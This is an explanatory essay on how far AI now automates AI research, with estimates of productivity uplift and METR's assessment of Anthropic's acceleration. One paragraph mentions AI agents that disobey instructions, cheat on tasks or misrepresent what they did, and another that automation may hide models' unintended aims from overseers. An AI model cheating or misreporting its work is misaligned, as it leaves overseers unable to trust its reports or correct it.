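# AI that speeds up AI research: how far it has gone, and whether it should make people more or less worried

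## How AI can take part in making AI, and why this bears on fear of AI

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. AI R&D automation means handing some or all of this work to AI systems. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the other companies that build the most advanced models already automate a good deal of it. Their current models write code, run experiments and prepare training material for the models that will replace them. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) would occur if AI systems designed and built their own successors, and those successors then did the same, with little or no human involvement.

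In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, brought together AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters for a workshop on using AI to speed up AI research. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that some observers see the early stages of a loop in which AI improves AI, while others compare the change to the move from paper to spreadsheets. Judging between these views requires knowing how a model is made and which parts of that work AI now does.

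### How a model comes about

The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Each model contains a huge collection of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers a little at a time, using an enormous amount of text, until the predictions are good.

Making a new AI model starts with an idea. A researcher may suspect that a different mix of training text would make a model better at mathematics, or that a change in its internal design would save computing time. There are always more ideas than the available chips can test, so somebody has to choose among them. Engineers write the code and run the experiment on a small model, and the researchers work out what the result means. Ideas that do well go into a full training run, which uses a very large number of chips and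 can last three months or more. The company then trains the model further on examples of good answers and on practice tasks, such as coding problems, where a program can check the outcome. Finally, it tests what the model can do and how it misbehaves, and the results shape the next choice of ideas.

Toner and colleagues rank these tasks by how hard they seem to automate. Engineering is the easiest, followed by running experiments, then coming up with ideas. Strategy, which means setting a direction and deciding what comes first, is the hardest. AI has progressed through these tasks in roughly that order.

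Engineering also took up most of researchers' time. All the AI researchers whom the research group Epoch AI interviewed in 2024 said that engineering and debugging could be time-consuming, whereas thinking up hypotheses seemed quick by comparison. Two years later, models do most of the coding. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

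AI agents, which are models that can run programs and carry out long tasks on their own, now fix research infrastructure and run experiments as well as writing the code for them, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026. Scribner's *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (2026) reports that an OpenAI employee said in September that the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running the experiments under human direction.

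Developers also use AI to train models. Models write and filter training text, and they grade other models' answers on a massive scale, a job that once needed human judges. One company employee who attended the Georgetown workshop was using AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for future models, far more than he could have made himself. OpenAI also reports using agents to evaluate and secure future models.

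AISI notes that models propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Anthropic likewise finds large gaps in Claude's ability to choose goals, even where Claude matches or beats skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment. Companies also can't simply leave agents unsupervised, because they sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done, and OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) list these faults in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, though on the whole they expect automation to go far and fast.

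### Four claims of rising strength

"AI building AI" can mean at least four things, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

1. Assistance: AI helps researchers, who still do most of the work.
2. Delegation: AI does most of the work, while people choose the goals and judge the results.
3. Recursive self-improvement: AI designs and builds its own successor, which then does the same, with little or no human part.
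4. Intelligence explosion: the cycle keeps getting faster, because each generation of AI speeds up work on the next.

Nobody disputes that AI assists with AI research, but whether people now delegate that research to AI depends on the measure. Measured by code, they do, at least at Anthropic. Chan and colleagues also cite a broader Anthropic figure, the share of all R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision. That share rose steeply, from 1% in March to 26% in August 2026, but was still a minority of the work.

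Recursive self-improvement (RSI) in the full sense has not happened. "We are not there yet," Anthropic wrote in June, adding that it was not inevitable either. But *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) examined 114 studies in which researchers had built and tested a loop that improves an AI system, and in 90 of them the researchers called their loop recursive self-improvement. A reader who sees the phrase in a headline or a paper's title therefore learns very little about how much of the work humans were still doing.

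Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration that would squeeze years of progress into months or less. They think one is possible, based on preliminary evidence, but say that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level that would trigger it.

Evidence for one claim does not carry over to the next. Evidence of delegation, for example, does not establish RSI, because the tasks that AI has taken over may differ in kind from those that remain. They may, for instance, be unusually easy to describe and check. A company whose agents write all its code may still depend on a few dozen people to decide what is worth building, and the amount of code the agents write does not show whether they could replace those people. Some participants in the Georgetown workshop expected this outcome. Others thought that fast progress might keep creating new kinds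 of work for people that AI could not yet do.

Whether RSI would lead to an explosion is just as uncertain. If a system built its successor without help once a year, and each successor was one per cent better than the last, that would be recursive self-improvement, but it would alarm hardly anyone. For the cycle to speed up, each generation has to speed up research by more than its growing difficulty slows it down. Whether that would happen is both a mathematical and an empirical question. Chan and colleagues name several things that could hold the cycle back even with no humans in it: ideas get harder to find, experiments need chips, and long training runs take time.

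Progress could start to accelerate while people were still in charge. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never learns to choose research problems well, each researcher will steer far more work than before, and that this alone implies compounding acceleration. If so, a speed-up could come soon even if full recursive self-improvement (RSI) is far off. A sceptic would question the assumption that the few people left steering the work can keep up.

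### Where the idea comes from

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could far surpass any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, Good reasoned that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the passage in full and credits the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularizing the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI).

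The first half of the argument is nearly airtight because Good builds the conclusion into the definition, since a machine that beats humans at everything also beats them at designing machines. The weak word is "unquestionably", because the machine's ability to design a better one does not settle how much better it would be or how long the next step would take. Good also starts with a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task, so the argument does not directly apply to the present case, where AI is better than people at some parts of the research and worse at others. In the terms used above, Good begins at RSI and ends with an explosion, leaving out the lower two rungs, where the companies now stand.

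### Three cases that test the definitions

*递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), offers a usable checklist for recursive self-improvement (RSI). The system must identify its own shortcoming, propose a fix, carry it out and submit the result to an independent evaluation, and it must rely less on people with each round. The article concludes that the cases companies had made public by July 2026 only partly met this standard.

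Suppose a model writes a million worked mathematics problems and engineers train its successor on them. The old model has helped make the new one, which may well be better. Pickering (2026), in *The Myth of Recursive AI Self-Improvement*, classes this as AI-assisted development because people chose the objective, and people curate and check the data from outside the model. That seems right for this case, which counts as assistance, or as delegation if the model does most of the work. But the essay's subtitle, "Why AI Can't Build Itself", is a stronger claim than this supports. The fact that people choose the objectives today doesn't show that they will always have to. If the model found that its successor was weak at geometry, worked out what data would help, wrote the data, ran the training and decided whether to keep the result, the same million problems would be part of something much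 closer to recursive self-improvement.

A program that tunes its own settings searches for the ones that score best on a goal someone has fixed in advance, and it is finished when it finds them. It looks more like self-improvement because nobody else touches it. Anthropic runs a test of this general kind on each new model, giving Claude code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the same training run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The result is startling, but Anthropic still set the goal and the measure of success. Huxiu's article, which proposes five levels of regulation, puts automatic tuning towards a fixed goal on the second level, just above ordinary research help. It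 puts a system that forms its own hypotheses and alters its own structure on the third level, and full RSI on the fifth.

Researchers who surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improving AI from 2024 to 2026 draw the same line, between bounded and open-ended improvement. In bounded improvement, a system refines its answers or behaviour until the gains level off, and outsiders can measure how well it did. This is already routine in industry. Open-ended improvement has no fixed target. The researchers reserve the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) for this kind, and found it still limited on every measure they used. Self-improvement loops need an outside way to tell good results from bad, models that learn from their own output can degrade, and computing power runs out. How much a system improved also depended on how its results were judged. Gains were most solid when a formal checker, such as a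 program that verifies proofs, judged the results, and least solid when the model judged its own work. Better checkers would help with this, but not with choosing what to check, which is a large part of what people in AI companies still do.

Another example is the compiler, the program that translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, and use the old version to build the new one. If the new version produces faster programs, they can run it on its own code and get a faster compiler. This is recursion in the strictest sense, and programmers have done it for decades without causing alarm. Running the improved compiler on its own code again brings no further gain, because each new improvement has to come from a programmer. Chan and colleagues make a similar comparison with computer chips, which power the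 tools that engineers use to design better chips. They suggest that AI could differ in the size of its contribution. As AI systems replace people in more of the research, each advance speeds up a larger part of the work that leads to the next.

### Why this bears on fear

Toner and colleagues give two reasons why automation might make AI more dangerous. People who do less of the research understand the results less well, so they find it harder to notice when a model has picked up aims that nobody intended. And if progress speeds up, companies, governments and the public have less time to react to each new ability. Both risks grow with the share of the work that AI does, even before full RSI. Chan and colleagues add that a company or state with a sudden large lead could escape the checks that normally restrain it, though they also point out that AI could speed up safety research.

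Perceived risk, which is how dangerous people believe all this to be, is separate from the actual risk. Two rival claims are relevant to both.

One view is that AI built by AI would make people less worried, because the change would come gradually and look like ordinary improvement in familiar tools. The agents that speed up AI research would also help find faults in models and make them safer.

The other fear is that automating AI research would set off a race. Companies and states that expected the first to do it to gain a lasting lead would hurry and hide their work. Everyone else would then have more reason to worry, but would be less likely to know it.

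## What it means to say that AI speeds up AI research

How much weight either claim deserves depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. People who say "twice as fast" may mean any of four things. They may mean that one task, such as fixing a bug, takes half the time, or that one person produces twice as much in a month, including the time spent on meetings, reading and thinking, which AI has hardly changed. They may also mean that a company gets twice as much research labour from its staff and AI systems together, or that its rate of progress has doubled, so that its models improve as much in six months as they used to in a year.

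AI tends to speed up individual tasks more than it speeds up the improvement of AI models. A programmer who fixes bugs in a tenth of the time is not ten times as productive, because fixing bugs is only part of the job. If everyone at an AI company became twice as productive, its models would not improve twice as fast, because the company also needs chips to test its ideas.

Even "twice the research labour" is ambiguous. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an April 2026 essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, distinguishes serial from parallel acceleration. A twofold serial acceleration means that AI helps as much as if everyone at the company worked twice as fast. A twofold parallel acceleration is equivalent to doubling the number of staff, which is worth much less.

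### From one task to one person

A rule from computing called Amdahl's law connects the speed of a task to the speed of a whole job. If a share p of the work gets done s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and AI does 60% of that work ten times as fast. Those 24 hours shrink to 2.4 and the other 16 stay the same, so the week's work takes 18.4 hours and the researcher is about 2.2 times as fast. If AI speeds up 90% of the work by the same factor, the week's work takes 7.6 hours and the researcher is about 5.3 times as fast. Making the AI faster would help far less than widening the range of work it can do. Even if AI did 60% of the work instantly, the researcher would be only 2.5 times as fast. Anthropic has already run into this limit. As its staff and models produced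 more code, human review became a new bottleneck.

When AI speeds up one kind of task, people do more of it, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that they keep doing the same mix of work. In a May 2026 note, METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do on their own, works through a simple case. An engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pieces of code, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time that code takes, and the engineer, still dividing the day equally, writes four documents and eight pieces of code.

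The work the engineer used to do in a day took eight hours without AI and would take six with it, a gain of 33%, which is the figure Amdahl's law gives. The work the engineer now does in a day takes eight hours with AI and would have taken twelve without it, a gain of 50%. The employer's gain is somewhere between the two, depending on how useful the extra code is. The gap between the two measures widens quickly as AI improves. If AI makes coding five times faster instead of twice as fast, METR's measures are 67% for the old work and 200% for the new, and the gain in value is 124% under one simple assumption about what the work is worth.

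METR calls work that people do only because AI has made it easy a "Cadillac task". In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. That is a large speed-up in terms of time saved, but Anthropic lists the fixes as work that would not otherwise have happened. They were useful, but presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

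### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, the average Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain, because counting lines measures quantity, not quality. It also says it does not reward staff for writing more lines.

Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding, and AI made coding eight times faster. By Amdahl's law, their whole job would go only 1.8 times faster. For it to go four times faster, coding would have to have taken up about 86% of their time before AI, or AI would have to speed up the rest of the job too.

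Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, gets a higher number from the same count, though some colleagues disagree. If every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work to be of any use, engineers who spent half their time on that other work could at most have doubled their output of useful code, however fast AI wrote it. They wrote eight times as much code, so either the extra code was worth something without that other work or they were wasting their time.

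Kwa assumes that the extra code had some value and uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function. It multiplies code by other work, each raised to the power of its share of the researcher's time before AI. If writing code took up a share β of that time, and the researcher now produces M times as much code and the same amount of everything else, research output grows by a factor of M^β. If β is one half and M is 8, output grows by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

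The formula makes an assumption about how well code can replace other work, so Kwa also varies that assumption, using a number called the elasticity of substitution (σ). A low σ means that code and other work have to be used together, like left and right shoes, and a high σ means that one can replace the other, like butter and margarine.

| σ | How much faster AI must make coding, per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
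|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift is about the same whether code is a good or a poor substitute for other research work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers move their time to other work, so AI must have made coding far faster for them to produce eight times as much code, and that frees a lot of time. If it is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a modest speed-up is enough to explain the eightfold increase.

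This stability is partly luck. Near σ = 1, the logarithm of the uplift changes by about β(1 − β) × [−ln M + (ln M)²/2] for each unit of σ. The bracketed term is zero when M is e², or about 7.4, and eight happens to be close to that. If Anthropic's engineers were writing fifty times as much code, the uplift would depend heavily on σ.

The figure of eight is the weak point in this estimate. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and when Kwa allows for this, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write more lines for the same function. Kwa's rough central figure, from an earlier METR experiment, is 1.83 times as many lines, which would bring the uplift down to about two. People also use AI to write code that nobody much needs. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for watching long agent runs and a whole statistical analysis redone for one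 quick check. People may also write more code because doing it with AI is fun.

Kwa estimates about 2.5 and thinks a figure below two is unlikely. That seems a little too confident, because these corrections multiply. If AI needs one and a half times as many lines for the same work, and half of what remains is of no use, the eightfold increase becomes less than threefold and Kwa's formula gives an uplift of 1.6. But Kwa also assumes that AI helps only with code, which surely understates its help. If AI made the other work just 1.3 times faster, the original 2.8 would rise to 3.2.

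### Four times the output, by their own estimate

In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI. The question was about the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway, which should have excluded Cadillac tasks. Anthropic still expects that the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought hard about the question and METR has shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

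The evidence for that comes from a controlled trial in the first half of 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers, who listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

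This result is out of date as a measure of what AI can do. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and Becker and colleagues warned at the time that later models might well speed people up in the same setting. The lasting finding is that skilled programmers, judging work they had just done, were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

METR began another trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that ten developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, with a margin from 15% less to 9% more. Both margins include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

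METR does not trust these figures and thinks the real gain was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others did something else while an agent worked, so it was unclear how many hours to count. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), recent models speed developers up materially, but this kind of trial can no longer reliably show by how much.

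The remaining evidence comes from surveys, which are flawed. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was three times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on how METR phrased the question. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

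METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They know the 2025 result better than anyone, which may have made them more accurate or just more cautious. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample was far from random. Still, the gap between speed and value is a reason to discount Anthropic's fourfold figure. METR suspects that people answering such polls think of the tasks they now do with AI and imagine doing them by hand.

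Anthropic also relied on staff opinion in its February 2026 Risk Report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research in a dangerous way. Its main evidence was a separate survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, finds this evidence weak. The lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50%, so employees who saw almost no chance had to give the same answer as those who put it at 49%. The form also described the abilities in question as ones "we don't expect to see". Five people at first gave higher answers, and Anthropic asked those five to clarify what they meant. One of them never answered the question directly, and METR found that Anthropic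 had counted this as a no.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgment on its own tests and on months of public use during which nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field. More importantly, it objected to the question itself, because AI could greatly speed up progress even if people still chose the direction of the research.

### From labour to progress

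In its April 2026 report on the abilities and risks of Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that even if its researchers did get four times as much done, its models would improve less than twice as fast. Researchers need computing power to test promising ideas at scale, and each further increase in effort brings a smaller return. The company estimated that doubling the rate of progress by making researchers more productive would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger", which would mean about forty times. It did not publish the calculation.

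Redwood Research thinks AI progress would go twice as fast if researchers worked about five times faster. In its model, the speed of research is roughly labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If researchers work four times faster but have no more chips for their experiments, research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. But only about two-thirds of AI progress comes from research. The other third comes from training models with more computing power, which faster researchers do not change. Overall progress is therefore two-thirds of 2.1 plus one-third of 1, or about 1.75 times as fast. To double the speed of progress, researchers would have to work about 5.3 times faster. Kwa's calculation uses the same exponents but gives only 3.5 times, because it leaves out the larger training runs. Redwood estimates that the figure would be about eight in a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting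 group.

The result depends heavily on the exponent for labour, and 0.55 is a guess. Redwood also considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table applies Redwood's formula to three estimates of how much faster Anthropic's researchers work. The lowest, 1.55, was Redwood's best guess in April.

| Labour speed-up | Progress, exponent 0.3 | Progress, exponent 0.55 | Progress, exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
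| 1.55 (Redwood Research) | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 2.5 (Kwa) | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 4 (Anthropic's poll) | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2.1 times |
| Needed to double progress | 21 | 5.3 | 3.7 |

AI has doubled Anthropic's rate of progress only if the poll is accurate and labour matters as much as Redwood thinks it might. So Anthropic's conclusion that AI had not yet done so looks fairly safe. Anthropic repeated in June, when it released Claude Mythos 5, that it was "well short of" that point. It said the gains were concentrated in engineering rather than research judgment.

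The claim that doubling would take a speed-up of forty times is much harder to defend. In Redwood's formula it would require an exponent of about 0.25, lower than any value Redwood considers plausible. On a more charitable reading, which Redwood hints at, the poll may have captured a general impression of usefulness rather than a true speed-up of labour. If the real speed-up was about 1.5, ten times as much would be about 15, which is within the range in the table. The two sides would then disagree mainly about what the staff meant by "four times", and much less about how research works.

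Anthropic's threshold for concern also counts only the acceleration that comes from AI. Kwa notes that computing power is growing too, roughly tripling every year. If it grew eightfold over two years while researchers became 3.5 times faster, the same formula would make research about five times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. AI alone would have only just doubled the pace. Anthropic also tracks how fast its models improve, using their scores on a large set of tests. This avoids the argument over exponents, but it measures the combined effect of all these causes.

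## How much faster AI companies are moving because of AI

A small team from METR worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before and how much of any change was due to AI. It reported its findings on November 5 in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Most members judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI had become the main reason.

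METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, headcount, AI use and the computing power used for training, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Anthropic had also offered one member of the team a job. That person declined, and a colleague without the same conflict of interest reviewed their work.

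Outsiders usually learn of a model when the company releases it. By then the staff may already have been using it, and some models are never released. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR could place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones by dating them from the day most Anthropic employees could use them. METR didn't ask to try these models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can check only part of the argument.

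### How the index works

Most of what can be checked concerns one index. No single test can track progress for long, because models eventually get nearly everything on it right. Epoch AI therefore designed the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into one score per model. Anthropic keeps its own version, AECI.

The method behind it, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has an ability C and each benchmark has a difficulty D, on the same scale. In the standard form, the share of a benchmark's tasks that a model should get right is

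1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty gets half the tasks right. If a is 0.2, a model ten points better gets 88% right and a model twenty points better gets 98%. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best match all the known results, so no model has to take every test.

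According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online guide to the method, Anthropic's version (AECI) covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal tests to Epoch AI's public ones, so an AECI score doesn't mean the same as a public ECI score. To look for acceleration, Anthropic plots the scores against time and fits two straight lines, one before a chosen date and one after. It then divides the slope of the second line by the slope of the first, and a result of 1 means the rate of improvement hasn't changed.

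### Between 1.1 and 2.9

METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The new rate is about 29 points a year on METR's chart, as dprkay (2026) notes in *dprkay's Shortform*, so the old rate was about 15.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty about which models to include and how hard the tasks are. The index has no natural unit, so whether a rise from 150 to 160 is as large an improvement as a rise from 140 to 150 depends on how much harder the hardest benchmarks are than the next hardest. The same test results show much more acceleration if that difference in difficulty is large, because the newest models have then improved more.

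When METR tried other assumptions of this kind, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean progress has hardly sped up, to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so this range is a better guide to what the index shows than the narrower interval.

METR also ran the analysis on models from all developers, which gave 1.4 instead of 1.9. It offered two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case 1.9 could be more accurate.

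The team's overall estimate of about a twofold speed-up also drew on the redacted evidence. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, and that it was judging progress on well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether the answer is right. Nobody knows how far the same gains extend to work without clear answers. Still, many people had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

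### One jump or a faster climb

Claude Mythos Preview scored far above Anthropic's earlier models in April 2026. One large jump can make a line fitted to the scores steeper even if the pace of progress was the same before and after it. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in pace.

The jump in the Mythos scores could have causes other than AI speeding up research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the scores, raises the possibility that Anthropic had used more computing power than its past trend would predict, since leaked information described a new tier of larger models. If so, progress might later slow towards its old pace. Anthropic credited human research for the jump.

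METR's unreleased models make a single jump less likely, because they continue the steeper line. Including them raises the estimate from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic published earlier to about 1.9. But a mixture of the two is still possible, because dprkay had Claude redraw METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as the old one also matched the points well. The forecasts differ more than the fits do, because a single jump puts a company ahead of its old path by a fixed amount, while on a steeper line its lead grows every month.

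### Causes other than AI

Faster progress in AI capabilities doesn't by itself show that AI caused the speedup. In a July 2026 note on measuring AI research, METR pointed out that working out AI's share also requires estimating how much human researchers and training compute contributed. It also called progress in capabilities a lagging measure, because the gains show up only once a finished model has them.

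METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, so compute growth cannot explain the acceleration. Hiring is harder to rule out, because one Anthropic researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

A more serious rival explanation is a new way of training. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Companies train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score across the industry began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when these methods took hold. METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks that models can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. Its growth sped up by 40% in October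 2024. In a separate analysis of four measures of progress, Epoch AI found strong evidence that three had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models.

AI agents could do little useful research in 2024, so AI contributed little when the industry nearly doubled its pace the first time. A second doubling at one company could also have causes other than AI.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argues that both doublings may have the same cause. The 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show no such break that year, but they show one of about the same size in late 2025. On this view, Anthropic започна large-scale use of the new training methods later than OpenAI did. If AI had sped up research on top of the gains from reasoning models, one might expect some company to have doubled its pace twice, reaching four times its original speed,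 but each of the two companies appears to have doubled its pace only once. METR's 1.4 fits this explanation, because OpenAI's earlier acceleration would already be part of the baseline when the analysis includes all developers' models.

On Epoch AI's public scores, Anthropic's best result rose from 134.1 in October 2024 to 141.6 in February 2025, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that could reason at length. It then rose only to 143.8 by August. The margins are wide, about five points either way for the first score and roughly two to three and a half for the other two, but the figures suggest that Anthropic got a large gain from reasoning eight months before the break that METR measured. That counts against nostalgebraist's argument, unless the first reasoning model used the method only on a small scale. The slow progress in the spring and summer just before the break would also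 make the acceleration that followed look larger.

These explanations should become easier to tell apart over time. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, but predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. A company that spends little on reinforcement learning can increase that spending very quickly, but once the spending takes up a sizable part of the budget, it can grow only about as fast as the budget does. Anthropic's acceleration should therefore fade if it comes from increased spending on reinforcement learning, but last or increase as the models improve if it comes from AI doing more of the research.

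The index could also rise because of tuning to benchmarks. A company might train its models on tasks similar to those in its tests, but not copied from them, which would raise scores faster than general ability. This is hard for outsiders to rule out because most of the tests in AECI are Anthropic's own. METR's restriction to well-specified tasks partly addresses the problem, since models may really be improving twice as fast as before at such tasks, even if they aren't at everything else.

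### Where the 80% comes from

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration as it stood in October 2026. This was the team's subjective judgment, which METR called substantially uncertain. METR reasoned that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's part had grown since then. Much of the rest of its reasoning is redacted.

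The change over the year is plausible. Models released in late 2025 came from research done months earlier, and METR's own trial in early 2025 had found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. AI is unlikely to have caused most of an acceleration that began so soon afterwards. By the summer of 2026, though, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas.

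Staff also answered informal polls on the messaging service Slack by adding emoji to a post. On average, they reported that Anthropic's best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their work in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and its own experiments showed that such self-reports have been unreliable.

If AI accounts for 80% of the speedup, it alone has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is not quite double. An acceleration of 1.9 is a gain of 90%, and 80% of that is 72%. With METR's lowest estimate, 1.1, AI's effect would be barely noticeable. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

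### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI has published more detail than Anthropic about how its staff use AI, but less about the effect on its models. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, its agents had run for fewer hours in total than its people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

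The 3.1 figure measures how much OpenAI uses AI. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* works it out as 24.8 hours of agent running time for each eight-hour human day. That total includes agents started by other agents, and several can run at once. An agent might write in ten minutes what would take a person all day, or spend three hours pursuing a mistake, and the figure would count only the running time. So it doesn't mean that OpenAI gets three extra days of research for each day its staff work.

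The number of experiments is a closer measure of research itself. In August 2026, OpenAI's active experimenters ran more experiments per person than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that this number rose along with the use of its coding agents, but also that its computing power had grown significantly, which could have let researchers run more experiments anyway. The count also doesn't show how many experiments were worth running, and researchers may well choose experiments less carefully when they are easy to run.

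OpenAI sorted the agents' output into six kinds of work: deciding what to pursue, design, building, running, analysis and communicating the results. All six had grown since January. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category at the start of the year, and monitoring of training runs and technical help grew notably. High-level planning remained a tiny share. OpenAI measured output in tokens, the pieces of words that models produce, and a decision takes far fewer tokens than a program, so the small share doesn't by itself show that AI has little influence on plans. But OpenAI also says that people still set the direction of its research.

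Agents still needed help with long tasks. In the six months to July, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. But the agents had become good at fixing problems with the company's research systems. Researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main internal help channels, and one team stopped its support sessions because attendance had dropped.

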